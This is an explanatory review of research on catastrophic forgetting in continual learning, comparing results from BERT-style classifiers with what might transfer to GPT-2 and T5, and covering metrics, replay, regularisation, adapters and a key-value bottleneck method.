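# Do continual-learning findings from encoder-only language models transfer to decoder-only and encoder-decoder models?

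## What is the question, and which terms does it need?

Continual learning is the training of a single model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, with little or no access to the earlier data. Without countermeasures, neural networks trained this way tend to lose the ability to do earlier tasks, often quickly, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In language processing, much of the research on this problem used BERT, a model that Google published in 2018, or one of its close relatives, for classification tasks such as sorting news articles by topic or product reviews by sentiment. Most language models in use today, including the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, have a different design and generate text, so findings about forgetting in BERT may not hold for them.

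In *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, Diera, Galke and colleagues (2024) tested a new method for reducing forgetting only on BERT-style models and only on classification, partly because such models remain an efficient and accurate choice for classification. They acknowledge in the limitations section that this "raises questions about whether our results could generalize to other model architectures", and they leave other tasks, such as entity extraction and machine translation, to further study. It is easy to confuse transfer across architectures with transfer across tasks, because switching from BERT to a GPT-style model usually changes the task format too.

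### One sentence, three models

SST-2, a standard dataset of sentences from film reviews, includes one in which a reviewer praises the director David Fincher because he "artfully bends technical know-how" to serve "psychological insight". BERT, GPT-2 and T5 can all learn to give this sentence its correct label, "positive", but they produce the label in different ways because their designs differ.

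All three are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and recomputes the vectors layer by layer. The step that lets tokens influence one another is self-attention, which replaces the vector at position *i* with a weighted average of the vectors across the sequence:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\, x_j$$

A mask can force some of the weights to zero, and the choice of mask is the main architectural difference between the model types.

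BERT is an encoder-only model and has no such restriction, so its vector for "artfully" draws on both "film maker", which comes before, and "insight", which comes after. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the model by picking 15% of the tokens in each text at random, hiding most of them behind a placeholder, and training the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence really followed another. For classification, they put a special token in front of the input and fed its final vector *C* into a new layer with one row of weights per label. The label probabilities are softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where *W* is the new weight matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities, so the model can only output one of the given labels. In the base model *C* has 768 entries, so a two-label task adds 1,536 weights to the existing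 110 million. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights, old and new.

GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, is a decoder-only model. Its mask sets *w*ᵢⱼ to zero whenever *j* > *i*, so each token attends only to itself and to what precedes it, and the vector for "artfully" carries nothing from the rest of the sentence. Pretraining consists of predicting the next token, over and over, by minimising

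$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

One can train a decoder-only model to classify a review by putting a cue such as "target:" after the review and teaching the model to continue with a label such as "positive". The whole review comes before the label, so the label can depend on all of it, but each token's vector is computed only from that token and those before it. This method needs no new layer, because the label is text and the output head already covers the entire vocabulary. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 began to do tasks such as question answering and translation without task-specific training, so fine-tuning may sharpen an ability the model already has.

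*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, an encoder-decoder model with two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the review with unrestricted attention, as BERT does. The decoder generates the answer from left to right, as GPT-2 does, and also uses the encoder's output through an extra attention step called cross-attention. The input is the review with the prefix "sst2 sentence:", and the target is again the word "positive". T5's pretraining combines masking, as in BERT, with left-to-right generation, as in GPT-2. Raffel and colleagues dropped 15% of the tokens, replaced each run of dropped tokens with a single marker, and trained the decoder to generate the missing runs. For instance, they removed "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", and those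 words became the target.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | encoder-only | decoder-only | encoder-decoder |
| Attention over the input | whole input | earlier tokens only | whole input |
| Pretraining | fill in masked words | predict the next token | generate missing spans |
| Output head for a new task | new classifier, one row per label | existing head over the vocabulary | existing head over the vocabulary |
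| Result for the review | a choice between two labels | the text "positive" | the text "positive" |

A model that answers in text can also produce an answer that isn't one of the task's labels. Raffel and colleagues give the example of a model answering "hamburger" to an inference question. They counted such outputs as wrong and report that none of their trained models produced one. This suggests the problem is rare after ordinary fine-tuning, but it doesn't cover a model that has since been trained on other tasks.

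Each column of the table combines several features that researchers can vary separately. In *Pretrained Language Model in Continual Learning*, Wu, Caccia and colleagues (2022) put a linear classifier on top of GPT-2 and trained the model just as they trained BERT, so their GPT-2 kept its attention pattern and pretraining but generated no text. Raffel and colleagues instead kept the text output and changed the attention pattern. Their prefix language model is a single stack with unrestricted attention over the input. They note that on classification it closely resembles BERT, with the classifier built into the vocabulary head. A result about "decoders" may therefore be due to the attention mask, the pretraining objective or the output head. Model size also complicates comparisons, because the baseline T5-style model has two stacks and so has about 220 million parameters, roughly twice as many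 as BERT's base version.

### The learning settings, and their unreliable names

Forgetting also depends on what changes along the sequence and on what the model must infer at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the standard definitions. Suppose an image classifier first learns cats and dogs, then cows and horses.

In task-incremental learning, the model receives the task identity with each test image. If one task is to tell cats from dogs and another is to tell cows from horses, the model never has to tell a cat from a cow. Formally, it learns a mapping *X × C → Y*, from an input and a task identity to a label within that task. Each task can have its own output head or even its own network, and with separate networks nothing is forgotten. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore think the real challenge is sharing knowledge between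 tasks without using too many computing resources.

In class-incremental learning, the model isn't told which task an input belongs to and must choose among all four animals, so the mapping is *X → C × Y*. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) splits this into solving each task and inferring which task an input belongs to, and attributes much of the difficulty to separating classes that never appeared together in training. For example, no batch contained both a cat and a cow, so the model was never directly trained to tell them apart.

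In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same while the kind of input changes, as when a sentiment classifier trains on reviews of one type of product after another. The model maps inputs to labels (*X → Y*) without receiving the domain, which it does not strictly need because "positive" means the same thing for every product type.

Accuracy can differ greatly between the settings even when nothing else changes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150, a dataset of user requests in 150 categories, with ten categories per task and no protection against forgetting. Final average accuracy was 51% when the model was given the task identity at test time and 15% when it was not. Joint training, which uses all the tasks at once, reached 96 to 97% in both settings.

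Papers do not agree on the names. Some use different words for the same scenario. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023), for example, lists "multi-head" and "task aware" as synonyms for task-incremental, and "single-head" and "task agnostic" for class-incremental. Other papers use the same name for a different scenario, which makes mistakes likely. Diera and colleagues call the set-up in their main experiments "class-incremental" because each task brings new classes, but they give every task its own head and supply the task identity during both training and evaluation. That makes it task-incremental by the definitions of van de Ven and colleagues. Diera and colleagues also use "TIL", which almost everywhere else stands for task-incremental learning, to mean *task-type* incremental, where the kind of task changes, for example from sentiment analysis to paraphrase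 detection. Only their separate single-head experiment, which provides no task identity, is class-incremental in the usual sense. It is therefore safer to classify a set-up by whether the model gets the task identity at test time than by its label.

*Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveys two further settings that came with generative models. One is continual instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on a sequence of tasks, each phrased as an instruction with a text answer, such as translating a sentence, then summarising an article, then classifying a review. It fits awkwardly into the older scheme because it resembles both task-incremental and class-incremental learning. The instruction usually reveals which task to perform, as in task-incremental learning. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) had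 already suggested that a task's identifier could be a paragraph of natural language explaining how to solve it. But the tasks have no separate heads. They share one output layer over the vocabulary, as in class-incremental learning, so nothing in the architecture stops the model from answering one task with an answer that belongs to another.

In continued pretraining, developers train a pretrained model further on new raw text, with no labelled tasks. They keep the original objective, so a BERT-style model still fills in masked words and a GPT-style model still predicts the next token. Shi and colleagues sort this work by whether the text is new in date, subject matter or language. They cite TimeLMs as an example of updating by date, because it trained a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) on new Twitter posts every quarter. They use the term domain-adaptive pretraining when the aim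 is to fit the model to one field, such as medicine or law.

### Measuring forgetting

Most papers compute their scores from a table of accuracies. Let *R*ᵢⱼ be the accuracy on the test set of task *j* after the model has finished training on task *i*, and let there be *T* tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined the two measures that most later work uses. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end of the sequence:

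$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

The second formula leaves out the last task because no task follows it. Negative values mean forgetting, and positive values mean later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

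A model that learns three tasks in sequence might score 0.95 on task one and 0.93 on task two right after learning each one. After learning task three, it scores 0.60 on task one, 0.80 on task two and 0.90 on task three. Backward transfer is the average change on the first two tasks, (−0.35 − 0.13) / 2 = −0.24. Average accuracy is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 3, or about 0.77. Many papers multiply by 100 and would print the backward transfer as −24.

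Backward transfer alone can make a poor model look good, since a model that learned little has little to forget. In an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato on rotated images of handwritten digits, separate small networks, one per task, had zero backward transfer but an average accuracy of only 0.56 after one pass through the data. A single network trained on the same data in shuffled order reached 0.83. Backward transfer therefore needs to be read together with average accuracy, preferably alongside results from joint training and from sequential fine-tuning, which trains on one task after another with no protection against forgetting.

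Some papers instead report "forgetting", which Shi and colleagues base on a task's drop from its best score at any earlier stage. It can differ from backward transfer in size as well as sign. If task one in the example had risen to 0.97 while the model was learning task two, then fallen to 0.60, its forgetting would be 0.37, but its backward transfer would still be −0.35. The gap is small here, but it grows when related tasks improve one another's scores in the middle of the sequence.

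A bigger limitation, especially for generative models, is that both measures cover only the tasks in the sequence. A model may also lose abilities from its pretraining that none of those tasks test. Shi and colleagues call this vertical forgetting, and they call the forgetting of earlier tasks horizontal forgetting. To detect vertical forgetting, researchers compare the model's scores on outside benchmarks with those of the original pretrained model. Studies of continued pretraining usually measure perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the text that actually occurs, so a rise in perplexity on older text indicates forgetting.

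### The families of remedies

Surveys divide the methods in slightly different ways, but four families cover most of what researchers have tried on both encoders and generative models:

- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into the training data for the new one.
- Regularisation adds a penalty for changing the model too much. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method of this kind, makes the penalty heaviest on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.
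- Parameter isolation gives each task its own weights, by masking parts of the network or adding small modules, and as a rule it needs to know at test time which task it faces.
- A frozen backbone leaves everything below the output head as pretraining left it, so that only the head, or a small component near it, is trainable.

### What it would mean for a finding to transfer

Asking whether a BERT paper's findings transfer is too coarse, because such a paper usually makes several claims, including that a phenomenon exists (for instance, that sequential fine-tuning destroys accuracy on old tasks) and that some methods work better than others. It always reports numerical results and may also explain the mechanism. Any of these findings could hold for GPT-2 or T5 while the others fail.

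The weakest claim is that a phenomenon such as forgetting also appears in the new type of model. It is also the easiest to check, because it only requires comparing sequential fine-tuning with joint training on that type of model. In Wu and colleagues' class-incremental runs on CLINC150, BERT scored 96% under joint training and 15% under sequential fine-tuning. GPT-2 with a classifier on top scored 95% and 10%, so forgetting does carry over in this weak sense.

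For the ranking of methods to transfer, the method that works best on encoders must also work best on the other model type, whatever the exact scores. This sense of transfer matters most to someone choosing a method. In the same runs, the two replay methods came out far ahead for both models, and elastic weight consolidation did no better than using no remedy. Only an experiment that runs the same methods on both kinds of model can show whether a ranking transfers. A ranking can also change with the data. On the study's two other datasets, which have very uneven class sizes, the two replay methods swapped places for both BERT and GPT-2.

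The mechanism of forgetting is harder to identify. Wu and colleagues describe two possible explanations for BERT's forgetting. Training on new tasks may damage the features in the backbone, or the features may survive and the classifier on top may be the bottleneck. Both produce the same collapse in accuracy, so researchers have to examine the model's internals to distinguish them. They typically use a probe, a new classifier trained on the frozen backbone to test what information its features still contain. Two model types could forget equally badly and respond to the same remedies for different reasons. The difference would matter because a remedy that works by repairing the classifier has no obvious counterpart in a model whose only output layer predicts tokens from its vocabulary.

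That leaves the size of the effect, which I would expect to be the least portable of the four.

In the task-incremental runs on CLINC150, sequential fine-tuning left BERT 46 points below joint training and GPT-2 65 points below, with the same data and the same kind of classifier. Training details alone can produce differences that large. When Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained the same architecture sequentially on their rotated digits, backward transfer was −0.08 after one pass through each task's data and −0.40 after five. A gap between a BERT figure from one paper and a GPT-2 figure from another may therefore reflect only the number of training passes.

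## What has continual learning with BERT-style classifiers found?

Experiments on BERT and its close relatives, most of them published between 2019 and 2024, support six findings about learning classification tasks in sequence:

1. Sequential fine-tuning collapses when new classes accumulate under one output head. De Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, fine-tuned BERT on five datasets in a row and measured a final average accuracy of 18.4%, against 73.6% for joint training.
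2. Sequential fine-tuning does little harm when only the domain changes. BERT scored 88.50% after learning sentiment for ten product types in turn, and Diera and colleagues measured no forgetting.
3. A frozen encoder with a separate head per task often suffices when the task is known at test time. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, Diera and colleagues got 96.35% from a frozen BERT and 53.95% from full fine-tuning.
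4. Sparse replay helps much, and weight regularisation little. Replaying one old example for every hundred new ones raised the 18.4% of the first finding to 57.8%.
5. Much of the lost knowledge remains in the backbone. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, trained new probes on a sequentially fine-tuned BERT and recovered 75 to 77% accuracy, against 78.9% for joint training.
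6. Confining updates to a few parameters reduces forgetting. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Forgetting Prevention and Knowledge Transfer in Continual Learning*, reached 95.25% on 20 Newsgroups by training small modules inside a frozen BERT. Full fine-tuning gave them 52.50%.

### One classifier for all the classes

In 2019, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used BERT, then the state-of-the-art text encoder, in a continual-learning test that later papers reused. The test's five datasets cover news topics, Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews, Wikipedia article categories, and Yahoo question topics. They trained BERT in a single pass through 115,000 texts from each dataset. One linear classifier covered all 33 classes, and the model was not told which dataset a text came from. The paper calls this an "encoder-decoder" model, but the decoder is only the linear classifier, so the results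 are not evidence about models like T5.

After fine-tuning on five datasets in sequence, with Yahoo last, BERT scored 68.7% on Yahoo, 4.3% on Amazon, 1.1% on Yelp and zero on the other two. Random guessing among the 33 classes would score above zero, so the model had evidently stopped predicting the older labels.

The average ranged from 4.5% to 27.8% across four orderings of the datasets. The lowest figure overstates forgetting, because the Wikipedia categories came last in that ordering and BERT scored only 8.1% on them right after training on them. A separate model trained only on the Wikipedia data reached just 30.5%, against 95.9% under joint training, so part of the problem was that BERT failed to learn those categories in one pass. The other three orderings still averaged only 23%.

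Competition between labels seems to explain much of the collapse. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2021) used the same five datasets but told the model which dataset each text came from. The model, a smaller version of BERT called DistilBERT, lost 16.7 points on earlier datasets. The question-answering experiments by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues are consistent with this. In those experiments, BERT marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage, so one output layer serves every dataset and no new classes appear. Sequential fine-tuning scored 53.1 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and joint training scored 67.8.

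The replay method stored training examples in a memory, drew 100 at random after every 10,000 new ones, and made one update on them. Accuracy was only 44.6% in the ordering that ended with Wikipedia, while the other three orderings averaged about 65%. A fuller method, MbPA++, also adapts the model at test time. For each test text, it retrieves the 32 most similar stored examples, briefly fine-tunes the model on them, makes a prediction and discards the changes. This raised average accuracy to 70.6%, close to joint training, though it made predictions slower. "Sparse" refers to how often replay happens, since the main experiments stored every training example. With only a random tenth of the examples in memory, MbPA++ still reached 67.6%.

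Penalties on weight changes have worked less well. EWC, one such penalty, failed in Wu and colleagues' runs. It also did not help when Ke and colleagues trained small modules called adapters on 20 Newsgroups, where accuracy was 61.86% with EWC and 68.29% without it.

### The discrete key-value bottleneck

Diera and colleagues tried to limit forgetting by changing where the model stores what it learns. Their discrete key-value bottleneck, which they adapted from computer vision, sits between a frozen BERT and the output. The method cuts BERT's 768-number vector for each token into 64 pieces of 12 numbers. (The paper calls the pieces "heads", but they have nothing to do with output heads.) Each piece has its own codebook, a list of 4,096 pairs of a key and a value. For piece *z*<sub>c</sub>, the method looks up the nearest key and passes on the value stored with it:

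$$k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert z_c - \text{key}_{c,k} \rVert, \qquad \text{output}_c = \text{value}_{c,k^*}$$

Training updates the values but not the keys. A decoder combines the retrieved values into a prediction. The decoder is either a trainable linear layer or a plain average followed by a softmax, with no trainable weights. The averaging version did better in most of the continual-learning tests.

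Training on a text changes only the values that the text retrieves. If posts about hockey and posts about space flight match different keys, learning about one topic does not change the values used for the other. How well this separation works depends on where the keys are. Before training, the method places the keys at random and then moves them towards the encodings of sample texts. The study compared three sources of sample texts: the training texts of all tasks at once, which a real system would not have in advance; each task's texts as the task arrives; and Wikipedia.

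They also had to adapt the design to language. Averaging the token vectors before the bottleneck, as the vision version did with image features, cut accuracy on 20 Newsgroups from about 78% to 54% in ordinary training with a linear decoder. Sending every token through the bottleneck and averaging afterwards worked better.

The main comparison used three sequences. The first has ten sets of product reviews that share one head. The second splits 20 Newsgroups into ten tasks of two topics each. The third combines four tasks (textual entailment, paraphrase, sentiment and duplicate questions) from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The last two sequences are task-incremental, with a separate head for each task. The table gives final average accuracy in percent, and its bottleneck rows are for the version without a trainable decoder.

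| Method | Product reviews | 20 Newsgroups | GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 88.50 | 53.95 | 62.12 |
| Frozen BERT | 87.42 | 96.35 | 71.90 |
| Frozen BERT with adapters | 88.71 | 65.61 | 68.74 |
| Frozen BERT with EWC | 86.21 | 96.80 | 66.54 |
| Frozen BERT with replay (DER++) | 84.30 | 59.68 | 70.64 |
| CTR | 88.73 | 95.53 | 72.71 |
| Bottleneck, keys from all tasks | 83.93 | 97.06 | 69.65 |
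| Bottleneck, keys from Wikipedia | 82.12 | 96.30 | 68.79 |
| Bottleneck, keys from each task in turn | 80.99 | 59.67 | 58.12 |

Every 20 Newsgroups task is a choice between two topics, so the 53.95% for full fine-tuning is close to guessing. Separate heads did not prevent forgetting, because the backbone kept changing. Backward transfer was −29.77, which implies that the fine-tuned model averaged about 81% on the tasks just after learning them, while the frozen model averaged about 97%. Forgetting therefore accounts for roughly 26 points of the 42-point gap at the end, and the other 16 arose because full fine-tuning learned the tasks less well initially.

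The frozen model's 96.35% also makes it look better than it is, because telling two newsgroups apart is easy. When Diera and colleagues trained on all 20 groups at once, frozen BERT scored 72.11% and fine-tuned BERT 84.06%. The result also varies somewhat between studies. Using the same ten-task split, Ke and colleagues got 83.28% from a frozen BERT with a small convolutional network on top, and measured almost nine points of forgetting. Because the backbone was frozen, the forgetting must have occurred in the layers above it.

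EWC's 96.80% does not show that weight regularisation helps, because freezing BERT achieves nearly the same without it. DER++ is harder to reconcile with the finding on replay, because it replays stored examples and trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs on them, yet it ended 37 points below the frozen model with no remedy for forgetting. The evidence for replay is therefore strongest where all classes share one head.

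Diera and colleagues tested that setting on two sets of Reuters news articles, R8 and R52, which have 8 and 52 classes, with 100 training examples per class. R8 classes arrived one at a time and R52 classes in pairs, with no task identity. On R8, fine-tuned and frozen BERT both finished at 3.42% accuracy. The frozen backbone's weights did not change, so that model's collapse was entirely in the classifier. Accuracy was 49.47% just after the largest class arrived and 0.45% just after the next class, the smallest. This drop would be expected if the model gave every article the newest label, which training did not discourage because each step contained only one class. EWC ended at 2.64% and replay at about 17%.

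The bottleneck with Wikipedia keys scored between 81% and 82% on R8. On R52 it scored 45.04%, compared with 35.75% for replay and 3.38% for both plain models. This is the best evidence for the method, although both test sets are small and the classes came in a single fixed order. When the keys were set from each task in turn, its R52 score fell to 3.62%, so the method needs broad text in advance. It trains quickly, however. One epoch on a 20 Newsgroups task took about two seconds, compared with nine for full fine-tuning and 195 for CTR.

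The bottleneck did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the product reviews, by 6.4 points with Wikipedia keys and 4.6 points with keys from all the tasks. Diera and colleagues attribute this to the same separation that prevents forgetting. What the model learns about the word "disappointing" from a toy review should help it classify film reviews, but the bottleneck may store it in values that it rarely retrieves for film reviews.

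### When only the domain changes

Full fine-tuning had a slightly positive backward transfer of +0.29 on the product reviews. However, Ke and colleagues reported only 73.08% for full fine-tuning on the same ten product types. They studied task-incremental learning, with a separate head for each product, while Diera's models used a single shared head.

The contrast is sharper in a second pair of experiments. For the same 19 products, Ke and colleagues trained BERT to judge opinions about one aspect of a product, such as the sound quality of a phone. With a separate head for each product, sequential fine-tuning ended at 49.60%. A companion paper, *CLASSIC* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2021), used one shared head for all 19 products and gave no task identity at test time, and sequential fine-tuning ended at 80.48%. The difference in heads is the likely reason. A separate head stops training when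 its task ends, while the backbone keeps moving away from the features the head was fitted to. A shared head keeps training along with the backbone, and because the labels mean the same thing for every product, each new task trains it on the same kind of decision. Neither paper set out to test this explanation, but it fits both pairs of results. It also means that knowing the task identity does not always make continual learning easier.

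Even with a shared head, sequential fine-tuning still did some harm on these smaller tasks. Training a separate model for each product gave an average of 85.84%, about five points above sequential fine-tuning. Seventeen of the 19 products had fewer than 700 training sentences, while Diera's review tasks had 4,000 examples each. The finding that domain changes do little harm therefore comes mainly from larger datasets of whole reviews with two possible labels.

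Frozen BERT scored 86.85% here, better than full fine-tuning, and CLASSIC reached 90.22%. CLASSIC trains adapters, which are small two-layer networks inserted into each layer of a frozen BERT. A mask records which adapter units each task uses and blocks later changes to them. Masks alone would require the task identity at test time, so while CLASSIC learns a new product, it also trains the current model to match the outputs of the earlier masked models. This lets a single final model handle every product. Another loss term pulls the features of related tasks together to help the new task draw on the old ones.

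### Small modules and transfer between tasks

Ke and colleagues designed CTR, the earlier entry in the table, to try to prevent forgetting and share knowledge between tasks at once. These goals conflict because sharing lets a new task change weights that old tasks rely on. Each module that CTR adds to BERT therefore has two parts. The first has a small network for each task, estimates how similar the new task is to each earlier one, and opens connections only to the similar ones. The second uses masks to protect the units that earlier tasks need. Only these modules and the output heads are trained, and the model must be given the task identity.

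Removing the masks from CTR lowered its accuracy on 20 Newsgroups from 95.25% to 82.75%. Removing the sharing part barely changed it (95.22%), as expected, since the topics have little in common. On the 19 product tasks, however, removing the sharing part lowered accuracy from 89.47% to 86.14%. Transfer between tasks helped most when data was scarce. With 200 training reviews per product, CTR scored 84.34% and separate models scored 78.04%, but with 5,000 reviews CTR's advantage shrank to a point and a half.

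Removing both parts leaves an ordinary adapter that every task overwrites. It scored 68.29% on 20 Newsgroups, better than the 52.50% for full fine-tuning but far below CTR. Having few trainable parameters reduces forgetting somewhat, and protecting them from later tasks reduces it much more. Researchers are still working out when tasks should share parameters and when they should use separate ones. *Task-Oriented Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning in Text Classification* (2026) decides this from the angle between compact "fingerprints" of the tasks' parameters.

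### General knowledge of language

The new probes of Tao and colleagues show that features for the trained tasks can survive in BERT. In *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined whether the encoder also keeps its broader knowledge of language. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) on sequences of four or six classification tasks. After each task, they trained probes on the model's last layer. Four probes tested syntax, such as whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and three tested meaning, such as whether two sentences were paraphrases.

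BERT's average accuracy on the syntactic probes over the task sequence was 3 to 6.5% lower than the original model's, depending on task order. Its accuracy on the semantic probes changed by less than 2%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 17 to 20% on the syntactic probes and 8 to 11% on the semantic ones, yet Mehta and colleagues found that it forgot its trained tasks less than BERT did. A model that retains old tasks well can therefore still lose general linguistic features.

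Task order mattered here too. BERT lost the least syntactic knowledge when it trained first on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. That training improved the probe results, but later training on topic and sentiment tasks lowered them again.

In the first task order, replay raised BERT's final average accuracy from 47.75% to 67.62%, but the probes showed that the model lost more general knowledge than it did under plain sequential fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues also compared each new task's accuracy with that of a fresh BERT trained on the same task. The average shortfall was 0.67 points without replay and 1.6 with it. A method that penalises changes to the features preserved general knowledge better but learned new tasks less well. DER++, which had done badly on 20 Newsgroups, gave the best final accuracy and the smallest shortfall on new tasks. These differences are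 fairly small, and the study covers only short task sequences, but they show that accuracy on the trained tasks can fail to reflect other losses.

### Longer sequences and smaller datasets

The evidence that performance collapses with a single head and that sparse replay helps comes largely from one sequence of five datasets, though these contain plenty of data. The results for frozen encoders and for CTR come from sequences of ten to nineteen tasks, many of them small, and assume the model is told which task each input belongs to. CLASSIC and the bottleneck are the main exceptions to this assumption.

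Mehta and colleagues also tested a more varied sequence of 15 tasks, ranging from grammar to emotion detection, with roughly 8,000 to 14,000 training examples each. Forgetting was more severe than on the five-dataset sequence, even though the models were told which task each example belonged to. Larger models forgot less, but RoBERTa's base version, with 125 million parameters, did better than BERT's large version, with 336 million. The researchers attribute this to RoBERTa's more diverse pretraining text, although the two models' pretraining procedures also differ.

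*Memory Efficient Continual Learning with Transformers* (Ermis, Zappella and colleagues, 2022) tested longer sequences, of 20 and 60 tasks. Each task was to decide whether a particular tag applied to a text, with only 100 training examples. A fully fine-tuned model did well for the first two or three tasks and then quickly forgot them. A frozen BERT with separate heads forgot nothing but was clearly less accurate than one with adapters, because the heads alone had too little capacity to fit the tasks. So although freezing the encoder is often enough, it was not enough here.

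Giving each task its own adapter avoided both problems but added about 1.8 million parameters per task. To save memory, Ermis and colleagues also tried a single adapter with replay. It nearly matched the separate adapters for about half of the sequence, then its performance declined as the tasks exceeded its capacity. A pool of four adapters, which merged each new task into the most suitable existing adapter, stayed close to the best results.

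## Which differences between the three model types could change those findings?

Replacing a BERT classifier with GPT-2 or T5 changes several things at once, and each could increase or reduce forgetting. The table lists six differences, the predicted effect of each, and a result that would count against each prediction. The predictions are based on how the models are built and trained, and most have not been tested directly.

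| Difference | Expected effect on forgetting | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier or existing vocabulary head | Less with the vocabulary head, especially if tasks share answer words | The same model forgets equally with either head |
| Fine-tuning that resembles pretraining or not | Less of earlier tasks when the two match | A model that already gives the right label words a high probability forgets as much as one that doesn't |
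| Loss on one label or on many tokens | Deeper changes with many tokens, which are harder to reverse | Short and long answers to the same task change the same layers equally |
| Attention pattern and feature read out | More in decoders whose classifier reads the last token | A frozen decoder classifies as well as a frozen encoder of equal size and training |
| Cross-attention | Concentrated in the decoder half of the model | Freezing the encoder half prevents as much forgetting as freezing the decoder half |
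| Size, pretraining and instruction tuning | Less with more of each | Larger or longer-trained versions of one model forget more |

### Why a classifier stops predicting old classes

The last layer of a classifier has a weight vector *w*ₖ for each class *k*. If the backbone turns a text into the feature vector *h*, the class gets the score *z*ₖ = *w*ₖ·*h*, also called its logit, and softmax gives the probabilities *p*ₖ. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of class *y* is

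$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative with respect to a score is *p*ₖ − 1[*k* = *y*], where the bracket equals 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Since *z*ₖ = *w*ₖ·*h*, the chain rule multiplies this by *h*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - 1[k=y])\,h$$

Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so with learning rate η it adds η(1 − *p*ᵧ)*h* to the correct class's vector and subtracts η*p*ₖ*h* from every other class's vector. While the model trains on a new task without replay, the old classes are never correct, so every step subtracts from their vectors. *Dealing with Cross-Task Class Discrimination in Online Continual Learning* (2023) calls this gradient imbalance. The amount subtracted is proportional to the old class's current probability, so it is large at first and shrinks as that probability falls.

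This harms old texts more when their features are more similar to those of the new texts. One step on a new text with features *h* changes an old class's score on an old text with features *h*′ by −η*p*ₖ(*h*·*h*′). The score would not change if the two vectors were perpendicular, but in language models they usually aren't. *Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) found that the features Pythia-410m, a decoder-only model, produced for the CLINC150 requests all lay in a narrow cone.

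Suppose a classifier can already recognise sport and business articles and now trains on science, whose weights start at zero. To keep the numbers simple, the backbone is frozen, all feature vectors have length 1, the learning rate is 1, and training repeats a single science article. That article starts with scores of 2 for sport, 1 for business and 0 for science. The first update lowers its sport score by 0.67 and its business score by 0.24, and raises its science score by 0.91. If the dot product between its features and those of an old sport article is 0.8, the old article's scores change by 0.8 times as much.

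| Updates | Science article: probability of sport / business / science | Sport article: score for sport | Sport article: score for science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.45 / 0.25 / 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.27 / 0.18 / 0.55 | 2.11 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.17 / 0.12 / 0.71 | 1.89 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.12 / 0.09 / 0.79 | 1.76 | 1.88 |

After four updates, the classifier labels the sport article "science", although the article's features have not changed. The same process can explain why Diera and colleagues' frozen BERT collapsed on the Reuters articles when classes arrived one at a time.

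The formula also suggests why a small amount of replay can help a lot. Once an old class's probability has fallen to 0.01, each new text pushes its vector down by only 0.01η*h*, while a replayed example of that class pulls it up by 0.99η*h*. One old example can therefore offset about a hundred new ones if their *h* vectors have similar length and direction. However, replay may not fully restore the balance. *New Insights on Relieving Task-Recency Bias for Online Class Incremental Learning* (2023) reports that, with a small replay memory, the weights for new classes remain much larger than those for old ones.

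Stopping the downward pushes is one way to test this explanation. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) describes two methods. The "labels trick" computes the softmax only over classes in the current batch, so absent classes receive no gradient. A separated softmax normalises old and new classes separately. *SS-IL* (2020) proposed it after finding that old classes' scores kept falling. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019), a study of image classifiers, instead corrects the scores after training. It replaces each new class's score *o*ₖ with α*o*ₖ + β, where α and β are the same for all new classes and are fitted on a small validation set with the rest of the network frozen. This correction can't restore lost features, so any accuracy it recovers must have been lost in the head.

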